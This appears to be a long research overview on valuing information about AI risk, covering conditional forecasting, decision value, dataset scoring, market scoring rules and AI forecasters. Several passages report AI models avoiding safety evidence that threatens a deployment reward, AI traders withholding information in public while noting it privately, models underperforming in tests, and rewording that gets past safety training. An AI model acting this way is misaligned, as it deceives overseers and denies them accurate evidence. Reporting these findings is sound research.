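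| Experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment and poor signs for safety, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (popular question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative on average as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The popular questions about AI-made films and about a language model playing chess scored 0.00%.

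Superforecasters tended to learn more from questions about concrete harm, while experts learned more from questions about whether AI was aligned or how capable it was. The experts also found later questions far more informative (5.9% on average) than those for 2030 (0.63%). This is discouraging for anyone hoping for early warnings, because the people most worried about AI expected to learn little by 2030.

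The interviews may account for only part of the ninefold difference. Most of the 13 interview questions had done well in an earlier round of ratings, while the team chose the popular questions by how many people had answered them. The team also drew two interview questions at random from those with low ratings, and these scored 0.26% and 0.02%, in the same range as the popular questions. Screening by ratings could therefore explain much of the advantage, and screening hundreds of existing questions this way would be cheaper than interviewing experts.

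### How far to trust eight people

The high score for the administrative disempowerment question came almost entirely from one superforecaster. This person gave the event a probability of 0.5% but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Under the formula, this answer scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven must therefore have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, and most of them said the event wouldn't raise their estimate at all. Without that one answer, the advantage of the near-term questions would fall from nine times to about six.

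McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in the average because one unusual person among eight might represent a real faction in a larger group. That is reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend on who happened to take part. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two interview questions had average scores that differed statistically significantly.

The updates are also only people's predictions of how their beliefs would change. Seven of the superforecasters took another survey in early 2024, and two of them had raised their probability of extinction about fourfold since July 2023. For 13 of the 15 questions in the main results table, that increase is larger than the average update the group had predicted after a yes. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or working through the scenarios, might explain the change. If people's beliefs can change this much before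 any of the events happen, their predicted updates may be a poor guide to their real ones. The team proposes surveying the participants again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030.

Very small probabilities make such answers harder still. Many participants at first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their overall forecast, and the survey software asked them to revise. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay that builds on FRI's work, instead treats inconsistency as information. Its example is a forecaster who starts at 10% and, after thinking through both outcomes of a related event, arrives at 13%. If the forecaster gives 13% whether or not the event happens, the event is irrelevant, but the formula still gives it 0.0046 nats, or 1.4% of the maximum. That is about as much as the fifth-ranked question in McCaslin and colleagues'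 study, and it comes entirely from the forecaster reconsidering the original question.

Even the direction of an update can be unclear, and a funder who learns only that a question is informative doesn't know whether a yes would be good or bad news. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results online, a reader asked why experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely, since it could also persuade governments to act. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did might not expect this kind of warning to prompt an effective response. In a separate study by the institute with many of the same experts, a yes to a question about escalating disasters would instead have lowered their estimate.

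The participants had little reason to cheat. The team paid raters a fixed sum, and although interviewees could earn $1,000 if their interview produced one of the best questions, other people did the rating. If a funder paid proposers according to how much they said they would learn from their questions, a proposer could claim that an unlikely event would enormously change their forecast. The funder could check this only if the event happened. Rewarding honest forecasts about extinction is also hard, as the next section explains.

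### Overlap between questions

Scores for single questions don't show whether the answers to two questions would give the same information. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. The group's average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

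The number of combinations also makes exact Shapley values slow to compute, but here people have to supply the numbers. The 13 interview questions would form 8,192 scenarios, which would take one forecaster more than 136 hours at a minute each. A funder could instead choose the best single question and then ask forecasters how much each remaining question would add to it.

### Questions that would settle a disagreement

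An answer can teach two people a lot and leave them as far apart as before. FRI's value of discrimination measures how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. If their probabilities are $p$ and $q$, we can write the disagreement as the sum of the divergences in both directions, $\Delta(p,q)=D(p\|q)+D(q\|p)$. For forecasters $a$ and $b$, the value of discrimination is then

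$$\Delta(p_a,p_b)-\Big[r\,\Delta(p_{a|c},p_{b|c})+(1-r)\,\Delta(p_{a|\neg c},p_{b|\neg c})\Big],$$

where $p_{a|c}$ is $a$'s probability of extinction after a yes, and $r$ is a compromise between their probabilities of a yes. To find $r$, the team takes the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds.

Suppose Ann is the forecaster in the earlier example, who starts at 2% and would move to 11% after a yes or 1% after a no. Bob starts at 20%, thinks a yes is as likely as a no, and would move to 30% or 10%. Ann's odds of a yes are 1 to 9 and Bob's are 1 to 1, so the compromise is 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Their disagreement would fall from 0.451 to 0.236 after a yes or 0.216 after a no, for an average of 0.221. On average, the answer would therefore settle 0.230, or 51% of the disagreement.

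The value can also be negative. On average, a yes to "no aligned AGI by 2070" would lower the superforecasters' already small probability of extinction and raise the experts' large one. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have imagined a world without AGI of any kind, while the experts worried about AGI that wasn't aligned. A question that separated these two possibilities might be more useful to both groups. But two people could both be wrong even when the value of discrimination is high, because it only means that they expect to agree more.

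### What an answer is worth to a decision

In Ronald Howard's 1966 theory, information is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions. This value can differ greatly from the gain in log score, as in the deploy-or-halt example.

In the earlier example, Ann's probability of extinction is 2% now, 11% after a yes and 1% after a no. Suppose a government with the same beliefs could prevent the catastrophe with a precaution that costs 1 unit, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 20 units. The precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 1/20, or 5%, so at 2% the government does nothing. After a yes, the precaution would avoid an expected loss of 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 units at a cost of 1, a net saving of 1.2. A yes has a probability of 10%, so the answer is worth 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 units in advance.

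If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 5 units, the government should act only if the probability of catastrophe is above 20%, and it is below that after either answer. If the loss would be 200 units, the threshold is 0.5%, and the government should act whatever the answer. In both cases the answer has no value for this decision, even though it removes 13% of the uncertainty. It has value only if the threshold is between 1% and 11%. The study could have shown which questions matter to a particular decision by asking a policymaker for that threshold.

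An answer also has to arrive in time to inform decisions. The superforecasters' top-scoring question can be answered yes only after AI has killed more than a million people. Two of the experts' most informative questions are about 2070, which is too late for most decisions governments face now. The formula doesn't account for dates, and it gives its highest score to an event that happens if and only if extinction does. *The promise of conditional forecasting* therefore bans questions whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question. A funder could go further and count only answers that arrive before a specific decision.

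Howard's approach assumes that the decision maker makes the best use of the result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which defines value the same way, notes that people can give AI recommendations too much or too little weight. The losses are also especially contentious for AI risk, because people disagree about how to value extinction and how much a precaution would help.

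### When one test is better for every decision

A funder who can't specify the losses may still be able to rank some tests. By Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by summarising it or adding random noise. For example, a laboratory that reports only whether an AI system passed a test can never give a regulator more useful information than one that also reports the score. This holds whatever the regulator's losses are, provided the regulator interprets both reports correctly.

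However, most pairs of tests have no such ranking. The first section's 90% test is worth more than its test that certifies only safe systems when both mistakes carry a loss of 1 (0.4 against 0.15). When deploying a dangerous system carries a loss of 10, the 90% test is worth nothing and the other is still worth 0.15. Neither test ranks above the other under Blackwell's theorem, so the funder has to say which mistakes matter more.

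The theorem also assumes that a decision maker can ignore useless information. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) shows how this fails for an AI medical agent that consults other tools. The paper measures how extra evidence changes the log-probability that the agent gives to the correct diagnosis. The average change can be negative, because a trained model may not be able to disregard a misleading result. The paper proposes a separate program that decides which evidence to show the agent. If the program can choose to show nothing, its best policy is at least as good as never showing evidence, but the developer still has to find that policy.

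### Valuing a measurement before anyone takes it

Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing*, apply the decision-theoretic approach to data used to train a statistical model. They value the process that would produce the data, given what the buyer already knows and wants to predict. They prove that each valid measure of this value corresponds to a concave function that measures uncertainty. Entropy is one such function, and it gives the log-score gain used above.

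In a linear model, the buyer predicts a weighted sum of unknown quantities. If $x$ lists the weights, $\Sigma_q$ describes the buyer's current uncertainty and $\Sigma_p$ the uncertainty after seeing the data, the value is

$$V=\tfrac12\ln\big(x^T\Sigma_q x\big)-\tfrac12\ln\big(x^T\Sigma_p x\big),$$

or half the logarithm of the factor by which the data reduces the variance of the prediction.

Their example has two independent unknowns, each with a variance of 1, and a buyer who wants to know their sum, which has a variance of 2. One measurement records the first unknown plus three times the second, and another records three times the first plus the second, both with random errors of variance 1. Together, the measurements reduce the variance of the sum to 2/17, so they are worth ½ ln 17, or about 1.42 nats. A seller could instead provide only the difference between the two measurements. That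 difference depends on how far apart the unknowns are and gives no information about their sum, so it is worth zero to this buyer.

The buyer can calculate these values before seeing any readings, because in this model the remaining variance depends on what someone measures and how accurately, but not on the result. A funder needs to do the same when choosing which studies to pay for. If the risk from an AI system depended on the sum of its ability and its tendency to do harm, a study that measured only the difference between them would be a waste of money, however accurate it was.

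The value of a new dataset here is what it adds to the data the buyer already has. Ai and colleagues give an example with two equally accurate measurements of one unknown. The first reduces the variance from 1 to 1/2, and the second reduces it to 1/3. The second is worth ½ ln(3/2) = 0.20 nats to a buyer who has the first, but its Shapley value is ¼ ln 3 = 0.27. A buyer who used the Shapley value as a price would overpay by about a third.

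All of this assumes that the buyer has the right model, knows how large the measurement errors are and has described its existing knowledge correctly. These assumptions are reasonable for a well-understood instrument. But nobody has a reliable linear model of AI risk, so the formula is more likely to help with a narrow question, such as which tasks to add to a test, than with the risk of extinction.

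Ai and colleagues prove that a seller who can produce data to order can charge each buyer the full value of the data, even without knowing in advance what the buyer wants to predict. The buyer has no reason to lie about the prediction it wants to make, because data designed for a different one would be less useful. A funder that commissions the ideal measurement could therefore end up no better off than if it had bought nothing.

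### A score that discourages fitting the test

Once data exists, a payer may want to check how informative it is without rewarding people who tailor it to the test. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, propose scoring a dataset $D$ by how much it improves the prediction of trusted test data $T$:

$$\ln\frac{P(T|D)}{P(T)}=\ln\frac{P(\theta|D)\,P(\theta|T)}{P(\theta)\,P(\theta|D,T)}.$$

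Here $\theta$ is any possible value of the unknown that both datasets describe. The left side is a gain in log score. The right side is easier to compute because it depends only on the beliefs about $\theta$ given each dataset alone and given both together.

Suppose a developer starts with a probability of 0.5 that a system is dangerous. A contributor runs a test that is right 90% of the time, and the developer runs an independent test with the same accuracy. If both tests raise an alarm, the probability of danger is 0.9 after either alarm alone and 0.988 after both. The score is ln[(0.9 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.988)] = 0.495. Using the probabilities that the system is safe gives the same number. If the tests disagree, the score is −1.022.

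Two independent tests agree 82% of the time, so an honest contributor's expected score is 0.82 × 0.495 − 0.18 × 1.022 = 0.222. The expected score is −0.749 for a contributor who reports the opposite of their result and −0.263 for one who makes up a result at random. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting has the highest expected score, and that nobody can raise their expected score by deleting, repeating or rearranging data unless they use new information.

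They compared the score with test accuracy on small sets of images. In one case they removed mislabelled images, which should make the data more informative. In the other they removed correctly labelled images so that an irrelevant feature, such as background colour, was as common as in the test set.

| Images | Mislabelled images removed: change in score | Mislabelled images removed: change in accuracy (percentage points) | Images removed to match the test set: change in score | Images removed to match the test set: change in accuracy (percentage points) |
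|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +13.59 | +0.31 | −13.96 | +0.54 |
| Corrupted photographs | +1.53 | +7.29 | −4.68 | +0.82 |
| Stylised photographs | +20.95 | +2.74 | −2.75 | +1.00 |

Accuracy rose in every case, so a payer who relied on it would have rewarded both changes. The information score rose only when the researchers removed mislabelled images.

They then tried three ways of choosing data to train a language model to judge which of two answers people prefer. The least varied selection had the best accuracy on the original test set, at 92.61%, but the worst on preferences from Reddit, at 57.12%. The most varied selection reached 92.16% and 57.60%. The information score ranked the three selections in the same order as the Reddit results. This is weak evidence that the score predicts performance on other data, because there were only three selections and the gap was only about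 half a percentage point.

The guarantee depends on the contributor's data and the test data being independent once $\theta$ is known. A contributor who saw the developer's test result and copied it would score 0.495 every time, more than twice the honest average. The payer also needs accurate beliefs about $\theta$, which are hard to calculate for large models. Chen and colleagues approximated these beliefs with simple classifiers. They found the score could fail when datasets were too small to train a useful model, or so large that repeated samples from them overlapped.

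### New panels and automatic questions

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opens questions from the original conditional trees study to the public. Anyone can forecast the probability of extinction from AI, the outcomes of four of the most informative indicators, and the probability of extinction given each outcome. More forecasters could show whether the unusual answers in that study reflect a common view.

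The Forecasting Research Institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from the institute, reports that the fourth set of questions focused on whether using AI to develop AI could make its capabilities grow explosively. Researchers can compare the panel's forecasts with what happens over the next few years, which a question about 2070 doesn't allow. Choosing questions around one mechanism is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which mechanism matters most.

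Language models could make questions much easier to write. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small contest at a 2023 conference, in which participants rated questions without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated questions from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task as more informative than questions written by people. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) automatically generated questions from daily news and used them to train models to forecast. Hillebrandt (2026), in *Paper-to-Forecast*, built a 13-stage system that turns research papers into yes-or-no questions and filters them by importance, tractability, neglectedness and urgency. These criteria are easier to apply than conditional forecasts, but they don't measure how much an answer would change anyone's beliefs.

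Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* argues that leading AI models write questions too vague for forecasters to answer without asking for clarification. Good Judgment sells human forecasters' services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though it expects some models to improve. Its objection still matters for the formula, because a vague question can score highly if each forecaster imagines a different event.

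### Safety tests and incident reports

Much of the recent work on AI safety tests describes how results should affect decisions without calculating the value of having those results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing a model both before and after developers add safeguards, because the two results together can lead to a better decision than the second alone. If the finished model refuses dangerous requests, the earlier test shows whether it has dangerous abilities that someone could expose by removing the safeguards. If it does, the paper suggests that the developer might offer the model only through its own servers, with restrictions. If the finished model agrees to dangerous requests, the earlier test helps the developer decide whether to release it or strengthen the safeguards first.

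To calculate the value of such a test, we would need to know how often it gives the right result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests before release don't reliably predict how models behave in use. Some models do worse in tests than elsewhere, and simple changes to the wording of a harmful request can get around safety training. In the deploy-or-halt example, a test has value only if its accuracy is above 90.9%, so a developer who can't tell whether the accuracy is 85% or 95% doesn't know whether the test has any value for that decision.

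The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models testing as an early-warning system that can fail by underestimating the danger or by detecting too late that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that regulators who demand strong evidence before acting should first work to produce it, and list 15 policies for doing so. This fits the government calculation above, where the answer was valuable because the government would otherwise have done nothing.

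AI models are also starting to make these choices themselves. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave models a deployment decision and the option of looking at safety evidence first, at a cost. Claude Opus 4.8 almost always looked, while o3 skipped the evidence most often. The models mainly explained their choices in terms of expected value, but they avoided evidence more when it was harder to get or when it explicitly threatened the reward for deploying. Howard's theory supports skipping evidence that costs more than it is worth, but not avoiding evidence just because the result might be unwelcome, since such evidence is the most likely to change the decision.

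Incident reports provide evidence from real use, but much of that evidence never reaches a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and a database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Dramatic harms to individual English-speaking consumers are more likely to reach a database than gradual or systemic ones.

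If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only 26% of incidents reach the database. If a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of incident has happened once, finding no report should then lower this only to about 42%. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, 74% of incidents would get through, and finding no report would lower the probability to about 21%. Better reporting can therefore make the absence of a report more informative. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that reporters say whether each detail is known, estimated or unknown, and that they link later reports to the first one. This would help a regulator avoid treating a guess as a fact or counting one incident twice.

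## A market that pays for each improvement to a shared model

A funder who asks forecasters how much an answer would change their minds has to take their word for it. A market scoring rule instead pays people for changes that improve a shared forecast, as judged by the outcome. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in 2003.

### Paying for a change in a forecast

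A sponsor posts an opening probability for each possible outcome of an event. Anyone may then replace the current forecast with their own. If the trader changes the probability of the outcome that eventually occurs from $p$ to $p'$, they receive

$$b\ln\frac{p'}{p}.$$

This payment is $b$ for each nat by which the trader improved the log score. It is negative if the change made the forecast worse.

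Suppose $b$ is 100 dollars and the forecast starts at 50%. A raises it to 80%, and B then raises it to 90%.

| Trade | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Profit the trader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% to 80% | $47.0 | −$91.6 | $19.3 |
| B: 80% to 90% | $11.8 | −$69.3 | $3.7 |
| Total | $58.8 | −$160.9 | – |

The last column assumes that each trader believes the probability they posted. Neither trader could expect a higher payment by posting a different probability, because a trader can't change the starting point $p$, and the expected log score is highest when $p'$ is the probability the trader believes.

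The sponsor can run the same market by selling shares that pay a dollar if the event happens, at a price that rises as people buy. To move the forecast from 50% to 80%, A would buy 138.6 shares for $91.6. A makes a profit of $47.0 if the event happens and otherwise loses the $91.6, which the sponsor already holds and so never has to collect as a debt.

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, explain that each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, which leaves the sponsor to pay only the last one. If the forecasts for the outcome that occurs are $p_0, p_1,\dots,p_T$, the sponsor's total payment is

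$$b\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+b\ln\frac{p_2}{p_1}+\dots+b\ln\frac{p_T}{p_{T-1}}=b\ln\frac{p_T}{p_0}\le b\ln\frac{1}{p_0},$$

because $p_T$ can't exceed 1. With an opening forecast of 50% and $b=100$, the sponsor can lose at most 100 ln 2, or $69.3, however many people trade. With ten outcomes that start out equally likely, the limit is 100 ln 10, or $230.

Because of the same cancellation, participants can't earn more by splitting their contributions across false names, as they can with Shapley payments. If A raised the forecast to 60% under one name and then to 80% under another, the two payments would be $18.2 and $28.8, which add up to the original $47.0.

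### Paying for a change in a model

In *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) extended this idea from a single probability to a whole model. They wanted an alternative to competitions like the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars to the first team to improve Netflix's film-rating predictions by 10%. A 9.9% improvement earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than a 10% one. Teams also had reason to hide their methods from each other, so most of the losing teams' work was wasted.

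Their mechanism works as follows:

1. The sponsor posts a model with parameters $w_0$, along with training data, and keeps a test set hidden.
2. A participant proposes to change the current parameters $w$ to $w'$ and pays a deposit.
3. The sponsor posts $w'$ as the new model, which anyone can change in turn.
4. When trading ends, the sponsor reveals the test set $X$ and returns each deposit, plus or minus the participant's profit.

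The profit is the reduction in the model's loss on the test set:

$$\text{Profit}=L(w;X)-L(w';X).$$

The participant cannot change $L(w;X)$, the loss of the model before their update, so they maximise their expected profit by choosing the $w'$ with the lowest expected loss. Abernethy and Frongillo prove this for a participant who knows the true distribution of the test data, and the same argument applies to anyone acting on their own beliefs about that distribution.

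For example, suppose a model predicts $y=wx$, with all quantities between −1 and 1, and the sponsor sets the loss at 500 dollars times the average squared error. The model starts at $w=0$. In the test set, $x$ is always 1 and $y$ is always 0.6, so the initial loss is $180. One participant moves $w$ to 0.4, which cuts the loss to $20 and earns $160. A second moves it to 0.6 and earns the remaining $20. A third moves it to 0.9 and pays $45. The sponsor pays a net $135, which equals the reduction in loss from the first model to the final one.

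The deposits are a serious obstacle because people with good ideas but little money can't afford them. Abernethy and Frongillo's rule for this kind of model requires a deposit that covers the worst possible test set, which for the first participant would be $800. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving vouchers to the first participants, at an extra cost to the sponsor.

A sponsor who pays participants the full value of each improvement gains nothing from the market, but loses nothing if they make the model worse, because they pay the sponsor for the harm. If the sponsor pays only 40% of the value, it keeps 60% of any gain and bears 60% of any harm. The sponsor could choose this fraction according to how much it trusts the participants.

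The mechanism takes little computing. Paying for 1,000 successive changes requires 1,001 evaluations on the test set and none of the retraining needed to calculate exact Shapley values. Finding a good change can still be difficult. Abernethy and Frongillo show that participants can efficiently find their best bet in the regression example, but their result relies on a loss with a single valley, which large neural networks don't have.

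Many contributors have data but don't know how to use it to improve a model. *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, 2015) describes a mechanism that lets them sell the data instead. It turns each data point into a change in the model and pays according to how the change affects performance on the test set. Sellers can expect to profit if their data is representative. The sponsor's budget remains limited. A version of the mechanism also adds noise so that the published predictions reveal almost nothing about any one seller.

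An honest seller can still lose money. Suppose a model predicts the average of its data, which is three points averaging 2, and the test set averages 4. A seller with the value 6 moves the prediction to 3, and the squared distance from 4 falls from 4 to 1. A second seller with the value 0 then moves the prediction to 2.4, and the squared distance rises to 2.56. The second seller loses money, even though both values may be accurate records from the same population. Sellers of single points therefore take on a lot of risk, which a hospital with thousands of records would mostly avoid.

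The sponsor can also choose a loss that reflects a decision. In the first section's deploy-or-halt example, the "model" could be the choice to deploy or halt, scored by that example's losses. If a tester's 95% report came back clean, the tester would change the choice from halt to deploy. The report's average payment would equal its value of information, 0.225.

But this would waste information that is useful only in combination, such as clean results from two independent 90% tests. Neither result alone justifies deployment, so neither tester would have a reason to change the choice, and the developer wouldn't learn either result. With the log score, both testers would move the forecast, and the probability of danger would fall to 1.2%, which is low enough to deploy. A sponsor who mainly cares about a decision therefore still has a good reason to pay for log-score gains.

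### The first to arrive takes the credit

When two contributors hold the same information, the market pays only the first to trade. In the example of A and B's identical test reports, whoever trades first, if honest, expects to earn 0.368 nats, or $36.80 with $b=100$. The other then finds the forecast already where the report would put it and earns nothing.

The market pays each contributor for their marginal contribution, given the order in which they traded. The Shapley value averages this contribution over all possible orders, which gives A and B $18.4 each. A sponsor could therefore make the market's expected payments match the Shapley values by letting honest traders in one at a time in random order. This would be fairer, but traders would again have an incentive to register under several names to get an early turn.

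Paying whoever arrives first also rewards speed over care. A laboratory that spends three weeks checking its results could lose most of its income to one that posts a rough forecast on the first day.

On the other hand, this arrangement helps people decide what to measure next. Suppose a laboratory is considering a new 90% test that costs $30, with errors independent of any earlier test's. If nobody has tested the system yet, the laboratory expects to earn $36.8 and should go ahead. If another laboratory has already posted the result of a 90% test, the new one would add only 0.146 nats, or $14.6, so it isn't worth running. Raising $b$ to 300 would increase the expected payment to about $44 and make the second test worthwhile, but it would also increase the sponsor's maximum loss to $208. The sponsor has to choose the question but doesn't need to know which tests are possible.

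### When it pays to wait or mislead

The log score's guarantee of honesty doesn't cover someone who trades twice, because their first trade affects what others do before the second.

Suppose an AI system will cause harm only if it has both a dangerous ability and a tendency to use it. Each has a 50% chance of being present, independently of the other, so the opening forecast is 25%. A knows whether the system has the ability, and B knows whether it has the tendency. A trades first, then B, then A again, with $b=100$.

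If A trades honestly at once, the forecast goes to 50% when the ability is present and to zero when it is absent. A expects $14.4 in the first case and earns $28.8 in the second, an average of $21.6. B can then work out the answer and take all the remaining profit. But if A skips the first turn and B infers nothing from this, B will move the forecast to 50% or to zero. When B moves it to 50%, A knows the answer and earns $69.3 by correcting the forecast. This happens half the time, so waiting earns A $34.7 on average.

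Waiting would be a mistake if A and B each held a 90% accurate test of the same danger, with independent errors. The first to trade would expect to earn $36.8, and the second only $14.6, because the forecast would already include much of the second test's information.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, prove general results that cover both situations. If the traders' pieces of information are independent once we know the outcome, as with the two tests, trading honestly at the first opportunity is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing strategy alone. With a fixed number of turns, it is the only equilibrium. If the pieces of information are independent before we know the outcome, as with the ability and the tendency, honest early trading isn't an equilibrium. When such a market has no final turn, no equilibrium reveals all the information in finite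 time.

A trader can also profit by pushing the forecast in the wrong direction and correcting it later. Suppose A believes an event is 90% likely but lowers the forecast from 50% to 20%. B treats this as evidence and lowers it to 10%, and A then raises it to 90%. If the event happens, A earns $128.1 instead of the $58.8 from an honest trade, and the extra $69.3 is what B loses. If B had left the forecast at 20%, A would have gained nothing extra, because A's two trades would have earned the same as one move from 50% to 90%.

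Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues propose shrinking the payments as time passes. In the example of the ability and the tendency, when the ability is present, the sponsor would have to cut A's second payment by almost 60% to make trading at once better for A than waiting. Allowing each contributor only one trade is simpler, but it requires identity checks.

The final forecast can still be right even if traders delay. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses a theorem by Michael Ostrovsky about questions that meet a condition called separability. The price for these questions ends up reflecting everyone's information in every equilibrium, even if traders are strategic. The condition rules out cases where each trader's information looks useless on its own. For example, if an event happens only when two coin tosses match, and each of two traders has seen a different toss, both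 still believe the probability is 50% and neither trades.

Galanis tested whether AI agents behave as the theory predicts. Three agents with different private clues traded under the logarithmic rule on questions that all met the condition, and the clues together always revealed the answer. In 1,772 markets, the median final probability of the correct answer was almost 1 for the two easiest kinds of question, 0.73 for the third and 0.5 for the hardest, which required agents to reason several steps deep about what the others' trades implied. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on the three easier kinds but not on the hardest, where they often stayed near 0.5 instead of being confidently wrong.

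The agents also withheld information, disclosing much less in their public comments than in their private notes in 99% of the markets. However, they didn't seem to be following a plan. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market had several rounds left, and instructions to think ahead made no difference. More capable planners might use delay much more effectively, so these results are weak evidence that AI traders would be harmless.

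### Traders who can affect the outcome

A market on whether an AI system will cause a serious incident could give someone a reason to cause one. With $b=100$, a trader who moves the forecast from 5% to 90% and then makes the incident happen earns 289 dollars. The most a trader can earn this way is $b\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the forecast before the trade, so the possible gain is larger for events that seem less likely. The sponsor should keep this maximum well below what it would cost anyone to cause the event. That is easy for an earthquake but difficult for a question like "Will someone report a safety failure this month?", because a single employee could file the report.

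An accurate warning can also prevent the harm that a trader would have been paid for predicting. If a trader raises the market's probability that a system will cause harm after release, the developer may cancel the release. If the market then resolves to "no harm", the trader loses money for a useful warning. The sponsor could instead return everyone's money when the developer cancels, but then the trader would earn nothing for preventing the harm.

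Other people may care about the forecast and not the profit. Suppose the true probability of danger is 80% and a developer pushes the forecast down to 20% to reassure regulators. With $b=100$, the developer should expect to lose $83, and anyone who knows the true probability can expect to earn the same amount by moving the forecast back. This correction depends on informed traders having enough money and time to respond. A company with billions at stake would willingly pay $83, so the sponsor would need a much larger $b$ for important decisions.

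### Questions that resolve in decades or never

Long waits make even a certain profit unattractive. A's $91.6 worth of shares pays at most $138.6, but the same money invested at 5% a year would grow to about $243 in 20 years. The sponsor could pay interest on deposits, but traders would still have to trust that it would exist in 20 years.

Paying interest would not fix a market on human extinction. Nobody can collect a payment after extinction, so traders care only about what they receive if humanity survives. In that case, a trader who moves the forecast from 10% to 1% earns $9.5, whatever they believe. Traders would therefore push the forecast towards zero.

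In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters for how well they predict another skilled group's forecasts, rather than the outcome. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. In an experiment on questions whose answers could be checked, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid by the outcome. Karger and colleagues also used the method to forecast how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, including policies that nobody would carry out.

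The main weakness is that forecasters with unusual information have a reason to ignore it. An expert who thinks extinction is 10% likely but expects the other group to say 2% does best by saying 2%. The experiment can't show how serious this problem would be for questions about 2100, where forecasters differ enormously and never find out who was right.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, deal with part of this problem by comparing each forecast with that of someone who has more information. Forecasters report one after another, and each sees the earlier reports. After every report, the market ends with some fixed probability. All but a few participants then receive payments based on the final forecast. If that forecast is $q$, applying their score to a move from $p$ to $p'$ gives

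$$b\left[q\ln\frac{p'}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right].$$

Suppose A again moves the forecast from 50% to 80%. If the market ends at 90%, A earns 0.9 × 47.0 − 0.1 × 91.6 = $33.1. If it ends at 50%, A loses $22.3. Unusual information can now be profitable, because A can expect later forecasters to take it into account.

This only works if the later forecasters bring information of their own and use the earlier reports sensibly. If they just trust A's report and copy it, A could post any forecast, true or not, and earn money when the market ends at that forecast.

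*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two experiments with self-resolving markets, which settle without using the outcome. In one, by Ahlstrom-Vij, traders predicted the share of black balls about as accurately as traders in a regular market. The review suggests that these traders may not have understood how their market differed from a regular one, which would make the result less encouraging. In the other, by Slamka and colleagues, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the regular market. These are respectable results for short experiments, but neither experiment tested a question that would take decades to check.

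### AI forecasters as contributors

AI systems can now supply many of the forecasts such a market needs. In FutureEval, a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus, bots compete with each other and with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot in summer 2026.

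ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, produced a similar result earlier in the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported it in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

FutureEval scores every bot separately, so two bots with identical forecasts get identical scores. A sponsor paying for a better shared forecast would want to know what the second bot adds, and the tournament's team results suggest that extra bots soon add very little. In the spring season, which Wilson analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points. Teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2 points, with no clear difference between team sizes. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

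Large teams did worse mostly because they included weaker bots. Metaculus combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which gives a poor bot as much weight as a good one. The lack of improvement from two bots to ten is more informative, because all of those bots were good. The likely reason is that they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

### How much another bot adds

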